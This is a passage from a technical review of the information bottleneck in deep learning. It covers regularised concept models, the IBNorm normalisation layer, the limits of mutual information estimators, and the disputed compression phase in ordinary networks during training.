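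The size of the gain depends on the dataset. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, class accuracy rose for every model, usually by 1 to 2 points and at most by 4.7. One standard model went from 70.8% to 72.7%, still far below the 91.9% of a network that doesn't use the concepts. On aPY, a set of everyday objects and animals, two simple models gained 5 to 6 points and the more advanced ones gained less than 1.1. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.3.

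Leakage on CUB fell more consistently. One measure of impurity within individual concepts dropped from 4.69 to 2.01 for the standard model. For a model whose concept and class predictors had been trained separately, it dropped only from 3.77 to 3.58, well within the variation between runs. Correcting the regularised models' concepts by hand raised their accuracy steadily, whereas the unregularised standard model sometimes became less accurate partway through the corrections.

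Each model had the same training recipe with and without the penalty, but the regularised versions also needed a random encoder, so the penalty is not the only difference. Tuning was minimal. A sweep of six values of β on one model was inconclusive, and every experiment then used β = 0.5. By the paper's estimates, some unregularised models compressed the input more than their regularised counterparts, so the improvement in those cases cannot come simply from a smaller I(X;Z). The paper's explanation is that ordinary concept models discard useful information as well as irrelevant information.

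### A normalisation layer inspired by the bottleneck

*IBNorm* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the loss unchanged and alters the normalisation layers instead. LayerNorm, the usual normalisation layer in transformers, subtracts the mean of an input's activations, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. IBNorm first squeezes the activations towards their mean. Its three versions do this by dividing each activation's distance from the mean by a constant, taking a logarithm of it, or passing it through tanh.

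On ImageNet, a vision transformer scored 71.54% with LayerNorm and 76.83% with the logarithmic version. A 50-layer convolutional network scored 76.15% with batch normalisation and 79.18% with the logarithmic version. These gains are larger than most from explicit penalties, but there is a problem with crediting them to compression.

The version that divides by a constant should be equivalent to LayerNorm, apart from the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. If every distance from the mean shrinks by a factor of 4, the standard deviation does too, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. But Zou and colleagues report 75.82% for this version on the vision transformer, 4.3 points above LayerNorm. Either the two networks had different training conditions or the code differs from the published formula. The cancellation also contradicts their theorem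 that IBNorm always has a strictly higher bottleneck score than LayerNorm. Only the remaining 1 point, between this version and the logarithmic one, could reflect the shape of the squeezing function.

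## Can the two information terms be measured?

The finding that some unregularised concept models compressed their inputs more than regularised ones rests on estimates of I(X;Z). Such estimates can go wrong because the true value is infinite, because it is finite but estimating it takes more samples than anyone has, or because a computable bound is valid but far from the true value.

In classification, I(Z;Y) is usually the easier term to measure. It cannot exceed H(Y), and subtracting a good decoder's cross-entropy from H(Y) gives a lower bound close to the true value. Most of the difficulty is in measuring I(X;Z).

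### When the true value is infinite

Suppose a network's input is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one unit outputs twice that number. If a researcher divides the output's range into 1,024 equal cells and records only which cell the output falls in, the record carries 10 bits about the input. With about a million cells, it carries 20 bits. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that the exact mutual information is the limit of these values as the cells shrink, which is infinite here.

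The argument is harder for a layer with more units than the input has dimensions, because its outputs fill only a thin sheet of the available space. Amjad and Geiger's theorem covers this case with the correlation dimension, which describes how fast the probability that two random points lie within a distance r falls as r shrinks. If the activation function has no flat stretches, this dimension stays above zero in every layer, which is enough to make I(X;Z) infinite. ReLU has a flat stretch because it outputs zero for every negative input, so a ReLU network can map whole regions of inputs to one point. I(X;Z) can therefore be finite for some weights, but it can then stay constant as the weights change.

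When the true value of I(X;Z) is infinite, every estimate of it is wrong, because any number computed from data is finite. Amjad and Geiger conclude that such an estimate mostly reflects the estimator and the dataset.

Noise makes I(X;Z) finite, and if the network adds that noise to its codes whenever it runs, I(X;Z) is a real property of the network. If a researcher adds noise only for the measurement, the result describes a different system and depends on the chosen noise level. For a Gaussian code with variance 1, for example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 3.3 bits, and a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 6.6 bits.

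Dividing the codes into cells has the same drawback, and it also breaks the data processing inequality, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note. If a layer's outputs all fall in one cell and the next layer multiplies them by 100, the measured information rises, which is impossible for the true quantity. Amjad and Geiger still see a use for cells in a training objective, where the designer can use different cells for the two information terms and choose them to reward simple decision rules, without claiming to measure anything.

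### Counting

The oldest estimator divides each unit's range into m intervals, so that a layer with d units has mᵈ cells, and counts how many inputs land in each cell. With Q(Z) as the cell that contains the code, the estimates for a deterministic network are

I(X;Z) ≈ H(Q(Z))

I(Z;Y) ≈ H(Q(Z)) − Σ p(y) H(Q(Z)|Y=y)

where the entropies come from the observed fractions. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate because it treats those fractions as the true probabilities.

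As the cells shrink, nearly every input gets its own, and the estimate of I(X;Z) approaches log N for N inputs, whatever the weights. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 intervals per unit, which gives a layer of seven units about 22 billion cells for 4,096 inputs. The limit for that many inputs is ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats. The estimate of I(Z;Y) also fails, because when every input has its own cell, the cell determines the label, and the estimate equals H(Y) even if the labels are random.

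Larger cells avoid saturation but make the estimate depend on the scale of the unit's outputs. If the 4,096 inputs spread these outputs evenly over a range of 0.8, cells of width 0.1 give 3 bits. Doubling the weights doubles the range and gives 4 bits, although each input produces a different output in both cases.

### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced fixed cells with distances between samples. For each of N sampled pairs (x, z), their method finds the k nearest other pairs and draws the smallest rectangle, centred on the pair, that contains them. It then counts the samples that fall within the rectangle's width in x alone, nₓ, and within its height in z alone, n_z. The estimate in nats is

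I(X;Z) ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − 1/k − average of [ψ(nₓ) + ψ(n_z)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If x and z are strongly related, samples close in x are also close in z, so the two counts are small and the estimate is high. The resolution is finest where the data are densest, and in numerical tests the estimate was zero for independent variables, apart from statistical fluctuations.

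The method does badly with strong relationships. Neither count can be smaller than k, so the estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k) − 1/k. With 5,000 samples and k = 5, the ceiling is 6.8 nats. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan prove in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (2014) that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the true mutual information. In their example, one variable is a number between 0 and 1, and the other is the same number with a little uniform noise added. If the noise is a millionth of the number's range, the mutual information is 13.8 nats, and an estimate within 0.1 nats needs at least 900,000 samples. Their simulations required more samples than this minimum.

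The estimator assumes that the data spread evenly inside each rectangle, but nearly deterministic data lie along a thin line across it. Gao and colleagues fit a narrow, tilted rectangle to the neighbours and use its volume instead. In tests with 5,000 samples, the corrected estimate kept rising as they reduced the noise, while the standard one levelled off. The correction assumes that the relationship is locally straight. That is reasonable for a smooth curve in two dimensions, but a handful of neighbours are too few to determine the local shape of the data in a layer with hundreds of units.

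### Neural critics

Newer estimators train a second network, the critic T(x,z), to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, in which the code belongs to a different input. Belghazi and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *MINE* (2018), short for Mutual Information Neural Estimation. It uses a 1983 inequality by Donsker and Varadhan:

I(X;Z) ≥ average over real pairs of T − ln(average over shuffled pairs of eᵀ)

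The inequality holds for every critic when the true averages are used, and the best critic makes the two sides equal. But MINE estimates these averages from samples, and *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that the resulting estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

For example, suppose a code identifies one of a million equally likely images, so the true value is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Let the critic output c for a matching pair and 0 for any other. The average over real pairs is c. Only one shuffled pair in a million matches, so a batch of 1,024 almost never contains a match, and the second term is ln 1 = 0. The estimate is then c, which training can raise to 30 nats or 300. With the true averages, a c of 30 would give 13.8 nats, because the rare matches would greatly increase the second term.

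McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, traced the problem to these rare events. A valid lower bound has to allow for a match that happens once in N shuffled pairs but did not appear in the sample, so the estimate cannot exceed ln N. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed to prove that far fewer samples were enough, but McAllester and Stratos found that the proof misapplied Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded variables.

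Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan's bound removes the logarithm:

I(X;Z) ≥ average over real pairs of T − (1/e) × average over shuffled pairs of eᵀ

This estimate is a lower bound on average, even when computed from samples, but it varies enormously between batches. In the million-image example, the best critic gives 14.8 for a match and a very negative number otherwise. About 999 batches in a thousand then give an estimate of 14.8 nats, and the remaining one gives about −960. The estimates average to the correct value, but a single one is unusable.

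The contrastive bound InfoNCE behaves in the opposite way. It takes a batch of K pairs and compares each input's own code with all K codes in the batch:

I(X;Z) ≥ average over i of ln [ exp T(xᵢ,zᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp T(xᵢ,zⱼ)) ]

The critic's task in InfoNCE is a multiple-choice test with K options, and the bound equals ln K minus the critic's cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the bound cannot exceed ln K. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) gives a short proof. For a batch of 1,024, the limit is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. In the million-image example, InfoNCE would give 6.9 nats in nearly every batch, half the true value.

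The ceiling doesn't matter when the true value is small. In the physics problem of *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation*, the true value was at most a few bits. For natural images, the true value is probably not small, according to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021), so users train with large batches or store earlier codes for comparison. Poole and colleagues add that a critic can learn from small batches, but an accurate estimate of a large value still needs a large batch at test time. They also construct a family of bounds between the last two, with a ceiling of ln(K/α). Setting α to 0.01 raises the ceiling for 1,024 pairs from 6.9 to 11.5 nats but also increases the variance.

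### Using a known encoder

Many bottleneck networks use an encoder with a known density p(z|x), such as the Gaussian encoder of VIB. This removes the need for a critic, because ln p(z|x) is already the best one for InfoNCE. Poole and colleagues use it for a lower bound and an upper bound from the same batch:

lower: average over i of ln [ p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ p(zᵢ|xⱼ)) ]

upper: average over i of ln [ p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / ((1/(K−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ p(zᵢ|xⱼ)) ]

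The lower and upper bounds differ only in whether the denominator includes the input's own density. Suppose a batch has 1,000 digits, 100 per class, and the codes for each class form a compact cloud well separated from the others. The lower bound is then ln(1,000/100) = 2.30 nats and the upper bound is ln(999/99) = 2.31 nats, so the true value of 2.30 is known to within about 0.01 nats.

The gap between the two bounds widens when each input's codes form a separate cloud. The lower bound levels off at ln K, where K is the batch size. The upper bound keeps growing with the squared distance between clouds, because no other input in the batch gives the code appreciable density. The VIB rate can be loose even when there are few distinct codes, because its reference distribution may not match the actual distribution of codes.

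### How many samples a guarantee needs

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound holds at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then with at least 50 samples it is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time, whatever the distribution.

An example shows the idea of the proof. Someone draws 1,000 images at random from a large collection, and each image's code identifies it exactly. If the collection holds 100 million equally likely images, the mutual information is 18.4 nats, and if it holds 100 trillion, the mutual information is 32.2 nats. Even with the smaller collection, the chance that any image appears twice is only about 0.5%, so the samples provide almost no evidence about which collection they came from. A method that is nearly always right about the smaller collection must nearly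 always report at most 18.4 nats for it, so it will nearly always report at most 18.4 nats for the larger one too.

The general proof takes any distribution over discrete values and builds a smaller imitation. The imitation keeps the kN² most likely values, where k is a constant that controls the chance of error, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values. N draws from either distribution almost never repeat a value outside the most likely kN², so the pattern of repeats is the same for both. The imitation has at most 2kN² values, so its entropy, and therefore its mutual information, is at most ln(2kN²). The guarantee then limits the estimate to 2 ln N plus a constant for the imitation, and hence for the original. The result extends to continuous variables because their mutual information is the highest value that any division into cells can give.

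| Samples | log₂ N, the ceiling for counting, in bits | Ceiling for any guaranteed lower bound, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.0 | 27.2 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 39.0 |
| 1.28 million | 20.3 | 47.8 |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | 67.0 |

Certifying 100 nats of mutual information would take at least 4 × 10²⁰ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) treats mutual information as a KL divergence between two distributions known only through samples. This gives a stricter limit of ln N nats from N samples, which would raise the requirement to e¹⁰⁰ samples.

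The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions about the distribution, upper bounds, or estimates without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimate of the last kind. They write the mutual information as H(X) − H(X|Z), fit a probabilistic model for each entropy, and take the difference between the two cross-entropies. A poor model of X makes the estimate too high and a poor model of X given Z makes it too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It beat the lower-bound estimators in their synthetic tests, where the true value was known.

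### The 45-bit ImageNet rate

These limits allow a check on the 45-bit rate that Alemi and colleagues reported for their best ImageNet classifier. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. If X is a random choice from that set, its entropy is log₂ 1,280,000 = 20.3 bits, and no code can carry more information about it. At least about 25 of the 45 bits must therefore come from the mismatch between the codes and the standard Gaussian reference. This mismatch must also account for nearly all of the more than 10,000 bits at β = 0.

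If X is instead any photograph that could have been in the dataset, the 20.3-bit limit no longer applies, because there are far more than a million such photographs. The true value could then be close to 45 bits. Fano's inequality gives a lower limit. If one draw of the code is enough to reach the reported 80.12% accuracy on a thousand equally common classes, the code carries at least 7.3 bits about the label, and therefore about the image. From what is known, the population value is between 7.3 and 45 bits.

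The empirical value could have been computed. With a finite training set and a known encoder, p(z) is the average of 1.28 million Gaussian densities, so a computer can evaluate it for a sample of codes and average the result. The rate does not measure how much information the network retains about an image, though this does not affect the classifier's accuracy.

### What a limited decoder can extract

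Mutual information counts everything that an unlimited decoder could extract. Real decoders are limited, and some researchers prefer to measure only what they can use. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, adopt a quantity called V-information, where V is a chosen family of decoders, such as all linear classifiers:

I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − min over f in V of the average of [−log f(y|z)]

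V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible decoder, but otherwise it can be much smaller. For example, let the code Z be two fair coin flips and the label Y record whether they differ. The code determines the label, so I(Z;Y) is 1 bit. But a linear classifier can't achieve lower log loss than guessing, so the V-information is 0 if V contains only linear classifiers. If the network instead outputs whether the flips differ, the V-information rises to 1 bit. Processing can therefore increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information.

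V-information is also easier to estimate, because this amounts to measuring a classifier's loss on data, and standard learning theory gives error bounds that depend on the complexity of V. The formula is the same as VIB's lower bound on I(Z;Y) with the decoder restricted to V. Dubois and colleagues regard it as the right goal rather than an approximation to mutual information.

They replace the compression term as well. Their penalty measures how well decoders in V can learn arbitrary labels given to examples of the same class:

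minimise −I_V(Z→Y) + β × I_V(Z→arbitrary labels within each class)

If no decoder in V can separate two images of a cat, none can memorise which cats were in the training set. Dubois and colleagues consider the case where the input determines the label. They prove that if a code minimises the penalty while keeping all the usable label information, every decoder in V that fits the training data as well as possible also reaches the best achievable loss on new data.

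In practice, they assign random labels within each class, train several extra decoders to predict them, and train the encoder to make those decoders fail. This kind of adversarial training can be unstable, and theirs worked well only when they stopped the codes from growing without limit. The penalty also depends on V, so a code that is minimal for linear classifiers may still let a deeper network identify individual images.

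### Newer estimators

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach*, avoid estimating the two terms separately. They start from the formula for the best encoder in the exact theory and substitute it into the objective, which eliminates the encoder. Then they draw z from a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, and let the decoder r(y|z) absorb whatever mapping would turn those draws into the best codes. Only the decoder remains to be learned. With β on the compression term, the problem is

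minimise over r: −average over x of ln { average over z of exp[ (1/β) × average over y given x of ln r(y|z) ] }

When the ten digits are equally common and β is below 1, the best decoder divides the Gaussian into ten equally likely regions and assigns one digit to each. The objective then equals ln 10, the value at the corner of the bottleneck curve.

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true optimum as the number of samples grows, but their theorem gives no rate. On two small problems with known answers, the computed curves moved closer to the exact ones as the sample size rose from 32 to 128. On MNIST, their points almost coincided with the theoretical curve, while VIB's were well off it. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because their points clustered at the curve's corner, where the theory already places the solution for almost every β. The method also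 doesn't measure the information in an existing network's layer, and its implied encoder needs p(y|x), which is unknown for a new image.

In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) compress two related sets of measurements into codes of limited dimension and use neural estimators to find the smallest dimension that preserves the mutual information between them. Standard critics, which score a pair by embedding each side separately and taking a dot product, systematically overestimate this dimension because even a simple relationship may not fit that form. For two correlated Gaussian numbers, the exact log-ratio contains a product and two squares, so a dot product needs three dimensions to express a one-dimensional relationship.

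Their hybrid critic keeps the limit on dimension but lets the two codes interact through a nonlinear function. On synthetic problems, it recovers the right number of dimensions with a single oversized model instead of one model for each dimension. It also remained reliable where noise degraded the classical geometric methods. This use of mutual information is less sensitive to estimation error than most because it depends on where the estimate stops rising, not on its exact value. A critic with a ceiling such as ln K could still produce a false plateau if the true mutual information were higher.

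### When a penalty is enough

Training a bottleneck network requires only a penalty that has useful gradients and falls when the encoder discards detail, not the true value of I(X;Z). Validation accuracy shows whether the penalty works. Amjad and Geiger credit the success of bottleneck training to the noise, the decision rules and the substitute losses rather than to the principle itself. They suggest designing penalties directly for the properties a code should have.

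The direction of a bound still matters. The VIB rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z), so minimizing it limits the true value. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), which trains robots to imitate demonstrations, uses MINE to estimate how much information a code keeps about its input. MINE gives a lower bound, so an encoder could reduce the penalty by making the information harder for the critic network to detect, without removing it. The method can still help the robot, but a low estimate would not prove that the code is compressed.

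To guarantee that a code reveals at most 2 bits about a person's identity, a valid upper bound is enough. More is needed to check whether a representation is minimal, because that means comparing I(X;Z) with I(X;Y). More is also needed to show that a network's layers lose information about their inputs during training, because the estimate can change just because the scale of the activations does.

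## Do ordinary networks compress their inputs during training?

In the methods described so far, compression comes from a penalty that a designer adds. Tishby and his co-authors proposed that ordinary networks, trained only on prediction error, also compress. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky argued that hidden layers must compress the input, because a network cannot generalise reliably from a finite sample if its code is too detailed. They sketched where a trained network's layers should lie on the information plane, but not how training would move them there. Two years later, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that training has a short fitting phase followed by a long compression phase.

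### The 12-bit experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task small enough to run every possible input through the network. Each input is 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, so there are 4,096 possible inputs. The label is 0 or 1 and depends on a property that stays the same when the sphere rotates. Rotations sort the inputs into 64 groups, and a predictor needs to know only the group, so an ideal code keeps at most 6 of the 12 bits. The labels are slightly random, and an input carries 0.99 bits of information about its label.

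The network had five hidden layers, with 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units, and no regulariser. It learned by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies from different random weights, each on 85% of the inputs. They tracked the information terms with the counting estimator, dividing each unit's output range, −1 to 1, into 30 equal intervals.

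For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), I(Z;Y) rose in every layer. Over the following thousands of epochs, I(X;Z) fell, fastest in the narrow layers near the output. When the networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, their layers also lost information about the label during this later period, a loss that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared to overfitting.

They attributed the compression to noise in the training process. The slope of the loss differs from batch to batch. At first the average slope was much larger than these differences, but after about 350 epochs the differences were larger, and I(X;Z) began to fall at the same time. They argued that the weights then wander at random until they are as random as they can be while keeping the training error low. As a result, they claimed, the layer's output contains as little information as possible about the input.

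The last step of this argument is weak. Random wandering makes it uncertain which weights a training run will produce, but I(X;Z) describes a single network, whose weights are fixed at any given moment. Uncertainty about the weights therefore adds no noise to that network's codes.

On the same account, using many layers makes compression faster, because the number of steps in simple diffusion grows exponentially with the amount of compression. If one layer needs e⁶ ≈ 400 steps to lose 6 nats, six layers that lose 1 nat each need only about 16 steps in total. In the experiment, networks with one hidden layer still had too little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six hidden layers had all of it at the output within 400. This result fits the theory but does not show that diffusion caused the difference.

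### Why tanh units seem to compress

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the experiment with ReLU units instead of tanh units. The compression phase disappeared, but the networks still generalised well. Saxe and colleagues traced the original result to saturation. As training enlarges the weights, the outputs of tanh units move towards −1 or 1, and most inputs end up in the outermost cells. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading into new cells.

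The effect appears even in a single tanh unit. Suppose its input is a random number between −1 and 1, and its output range is divided into 30 cells, each 1/15 wide. The table shows the binned estimate of I(X;Z) as the weight grows.

| Weight | tanh unit, bits | ReLU unit, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

The tanh estimate rises and then falls, as in the 2017 experiment, while the ReLU estimate only rises. The true mutual information is infinite in every row for both units, so the estimates reflect only how the outputs spread over the cells.

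Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied publicly on OpenReview while the paper by Saxe and colleagues was still under review. They wrote that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators, one that smooths the codes with Gaussian kernels and one that uses distances between nearest neighbours. They again found no compression phase with ReLU.

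*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts this exchange and shows that both sides' results depended on the choice of cells. With 30 cells per unit, its ReLU estimates violated the data processing inequality. To avoid estimation, Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose units could take only 256 values. The next layer received the rounded values, so the rounding was part of the network. Since the 12-bit task has only 4,096 inputs, they could compute the mutual information exactly by counting the outputs.

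Each network was trained 50 times. With tanh units, the last hidden layer and the output layer compressed, while the earlier layers kept nearly all their information throughout training. With ReLU units, only the output layer compressed. The exact values therefore support Saxe and colleagues' findings on ReLU, but they show that compression in the tanh network was not purely an effect of binning.

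Lorenzen and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on MNIST. A network whose layers narrowed to two units compressed its inputs slightly but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and nearly all their layers kept the maximum possible information about the inputs throughout training.

### A neuron with four inputs

Adding noise to every layer also makes I(X;Z) finite, and it lets the network lose information even without rounding. Goldfeld and colleagues took this approach in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. They explain the result with one tanh neuron that receives the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. The neuron adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its output.

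Training sets the neuron's offset to about −2.3 times its weight, which puts the steep part of the tanh curve between the inputs 1 and 3. For four weights, the table shows the neuron's outputs before noise is added and the information that remains afterward.

| Weight | Output for −3 | Output for −1 | Output for 1 | Output for 3 | I(X;Z), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
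| 0.5 | −0.99 | −0.93 | −0.57 | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.86 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.99 | 0.8 |

As the weight grows, the four outputs first separate until all the inputs can be told apart. Then the outputs for −3 and −1 merge, and later the output for 1 joins them. These mergers happened at about epochs 1,000 and 10,000 of the training run, and I(X;Z) dipped each time. I(X;Z) ends at 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label, so the neuron has learned a minimal sufficient code. Without noise, I(X;Z) would be 2 bits at every nonzero weight.

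With much more noise, the representations of the three inputs in the first class overlap from the start of training. I(X;Z) rises as the two classes move apart and never falls. So even when I(X;Z) is finite, whether a network has a compression phase depends on the noise level.

Goldfeld and colleagues then added noise to the original 12-bit network. In its fifth layer, I(X;Z) rose while the codes spread out and fell once they began to cluster, at around epoch 80. A second version used a regulariser to keep the rows of each weight matrix perpendicular and equal in length, which prevented most units from saturating. It formed no tight clusters and hardly compressed, but it reached 98% test accuracy, against 97% for the first version. The first version's test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while its later layers were still compressing.

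Clustering does not require saturation. Goldfeld and colleagues also saw I(X;Z) fall in a network with no nonlinear activations, because its layers projected the data into fewer dimensions. Clustering also does not always lower the estimate of I(X;Z). When Goldfeld and colleagues divided the output range of each unit in a convolutional network for MNIST into just two cells, the estimate stayed near 9.2 nats, the maximum for 10,000 test images, in every layer and epoch. Yet the distances between codes showed that the codes for images of the same digit were moving closer together than those for images of different digits.

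### Geometric compression

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed 20 bodies of work on compression in neural networks. Six reported compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Six of the 20 argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation, and Geiger found the evidence against a link more convincing.

He concluded that much of this disagreement was only apparent, because different estimators measure different things even when their plots have the same axis labels. Most of them are sensitive to geometric compression. Codes can cluster, as with the saturating neuron, or the whole cloud of codes can shrink, as when weight decay (a penalty on large weights) keeps the activations small. An estimator with a fixed cell size registers both as a loss of information, while one that adjusts its cells to the range of the activations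 responds only to clustering.

The distinction explains several results that had looked contradictory. Some researchers found compression in ReLU networks only after adding weight decay. Others adapted the cells to each layer and epoch, and found that I(X;Z) could rise, fall or stay constant, depending on the random starting weights. Geiger noted that convolutional layers seem to keep every image in a dataset distinct throughout training, so networks can classify well without compressing in the information-theoretic sense.

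Geiger still considers the information plane a useful summary of geometry, since it describes an entire layer with two numbers per epoch. To plot actual information, he recommends networks in which I(X;Z) is finite and datasets large enough to estimate it.

### 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) followed that recommendation in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. Their networks have ordinary weights, but each unit in the fully connected hidden layers outputs 0 or 1, so a layer of d units has at most 2ᵈ output patterns and carries at most d bits. Because the network is deterministic, I(X;Z) equals the entropy of these patterns, which they estimated by counting.

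Counting patterns gives a good entropy estimate only if there are few possible patterns compared with the number of samples. Nothnagel and Geiger tested this by drawing 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent random bits, for which they knew the true entropy. Their estimates were too low from about 7 or 8 bits and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. By their rule, about 800 samples are enough for a layer of 7 units, and 10,000 for a layer of 10. An earlier study of binary networks had used only 60,000 images for layers of 20 units, which have about a million possible patterns.

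They trained 125 setups three times each, for 3,000 epochs, on the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Most setups varied the strength of weight decay, and the rest varied the width of particular layers. For each layer, they measured how far I(X;Z) had fallen from its highest value by the last 50 epochs. It fell by at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments.

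This is reliable evidence that compression happens, but it does not confirm the sequence that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described. In the networks whose trajectories Nothnagel and Geiger plot, I(X;Z) was highest in the first epoch. They suggest that small random weights produce varied binary patterns in these networks, whereas in an ordinary network such weights produce small activations that occupy few cells. Under their measure, a layer also counts as compressed if its information ends below its peak, even if it is rising again, as happened in one FashionMNIST network.

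The trajectories varied. One MNIST network ended with slightly more than 3.32 bits in its last hidden layer, which suggests nearly one pattern per digit, and reached 96.8% accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network lost information about its input early, before it had gained much about the label, and reached only 53.3% accuracy.

To test whether compression is linked to performance, Nothnagel and Geiger computed the rank correlation between final I(X;Z) and validation accuracy within each group of similar networks. A negative value means the more compressed networks were more accurate. The table gives results for the last hidden layer in nine of the groups.

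| Dataset | Network | What varied within the group | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-bit task | four small layers | weight decay | +0.55 |
| MNIST | wide first layer, then narrow ones | weight decay | −0.76 |
| MNIST | LeNet5, a small convolutional network | weight decay | −0.57 |
| MNIST | three small layers | weight decay | +0.38 |
| MNIST | hourglass shape | width of the narrowest layer | +0.78 |
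| FashionMNIST | three small layers | weight decay | +0.77 |
| FashionMNIST | bottleneck shape | width of the narrowest layer | +0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | weight decay | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | smaller LeNet5 | weight decay | −0.26 |

Across all 19 layers and groups, 12 correlations were significantly positive, 4 were significantly negative and 3 were not significant. Two of the positive correlations come from layers too wide for reliable estimates. Another four, including the two highest, come from the hourglass and bottleneck designs, where the design itself partly produces the positive correlation. The narrowest layer in these designs has between 2 and 10 units. A layer with 2 units can output only four patterns, so the network can recognise at most four of the ten classes, and both information and accuracy are low.

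The remaining results are still mixed. A layer can lose information because it discards irrelevant detail, or because the network underfits and discards information about the label too. Weight decay had no consistent effect on compression. In the MNIST group with a correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay increased I(X;Z) and lowered accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger found this surprising and left it for future work.

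### Redefining compression as synergy

Westphal and colleagues responded to the missing compression phase by redefining complexity. Their definition is based on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. For example, if a label records whether two coin flips differ, only the two flips together are informative about it. They argue that functions with more synergy generalise better, so a network should be penalised for information that it could get from only some of its features.

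With N input features Xᵢ, and X₋ᵢ for all the features except Xᵢ, their complexity term is

(1/2N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)]

Here Q combines the network's predictions with the labels, giving more weight to pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance. If the predictions are perfect, Q is the label, and the term is zero for the two coin flips. If the label instead copied the first flip, the term would be 0.5 bits. The ordinary I(X;Z), with the label as the code, is 1 bit in both cases.

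Westphal and colleagues trained networks with tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus or swish activations. On the ordinary information plane, only the tanh networks compressed, but the new complexity term fell late in training for all five. It also fell for small networks that learned arithmetic functions and for ResNets (deep convolutional networks with skip connections) trained on CIFAR-10.

These results do not support the 2017 claim, because the new term does not involve the hidden layers. It relates the inputs to the final predictions, so each network has one trajectory instead of one per layer. A fall in the term means that individual features, or all the features but one, have become less informative about Q, not that a layer has discarded information about its input. If a network predicts every label correctly, the term depends only on the data, so it cannot distinguish between two such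 networks that work in different ways.

The measurements also have the old weaknesses. Westphal and colleagues estimated the information by binning, because slower methods would be impractical at every epoch, and rescaled both axes from 0 to 1, which hides the size of the fall. When they repeated the tests with kernel smoothing, the result for the five activation functions held, but they could no longer interpret the ResNet trajectories. With a third estimator, based on Gaussian approximations, both the ordinary and the new terms often fell, and the new one often rose again.

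### How much a trained layer discards

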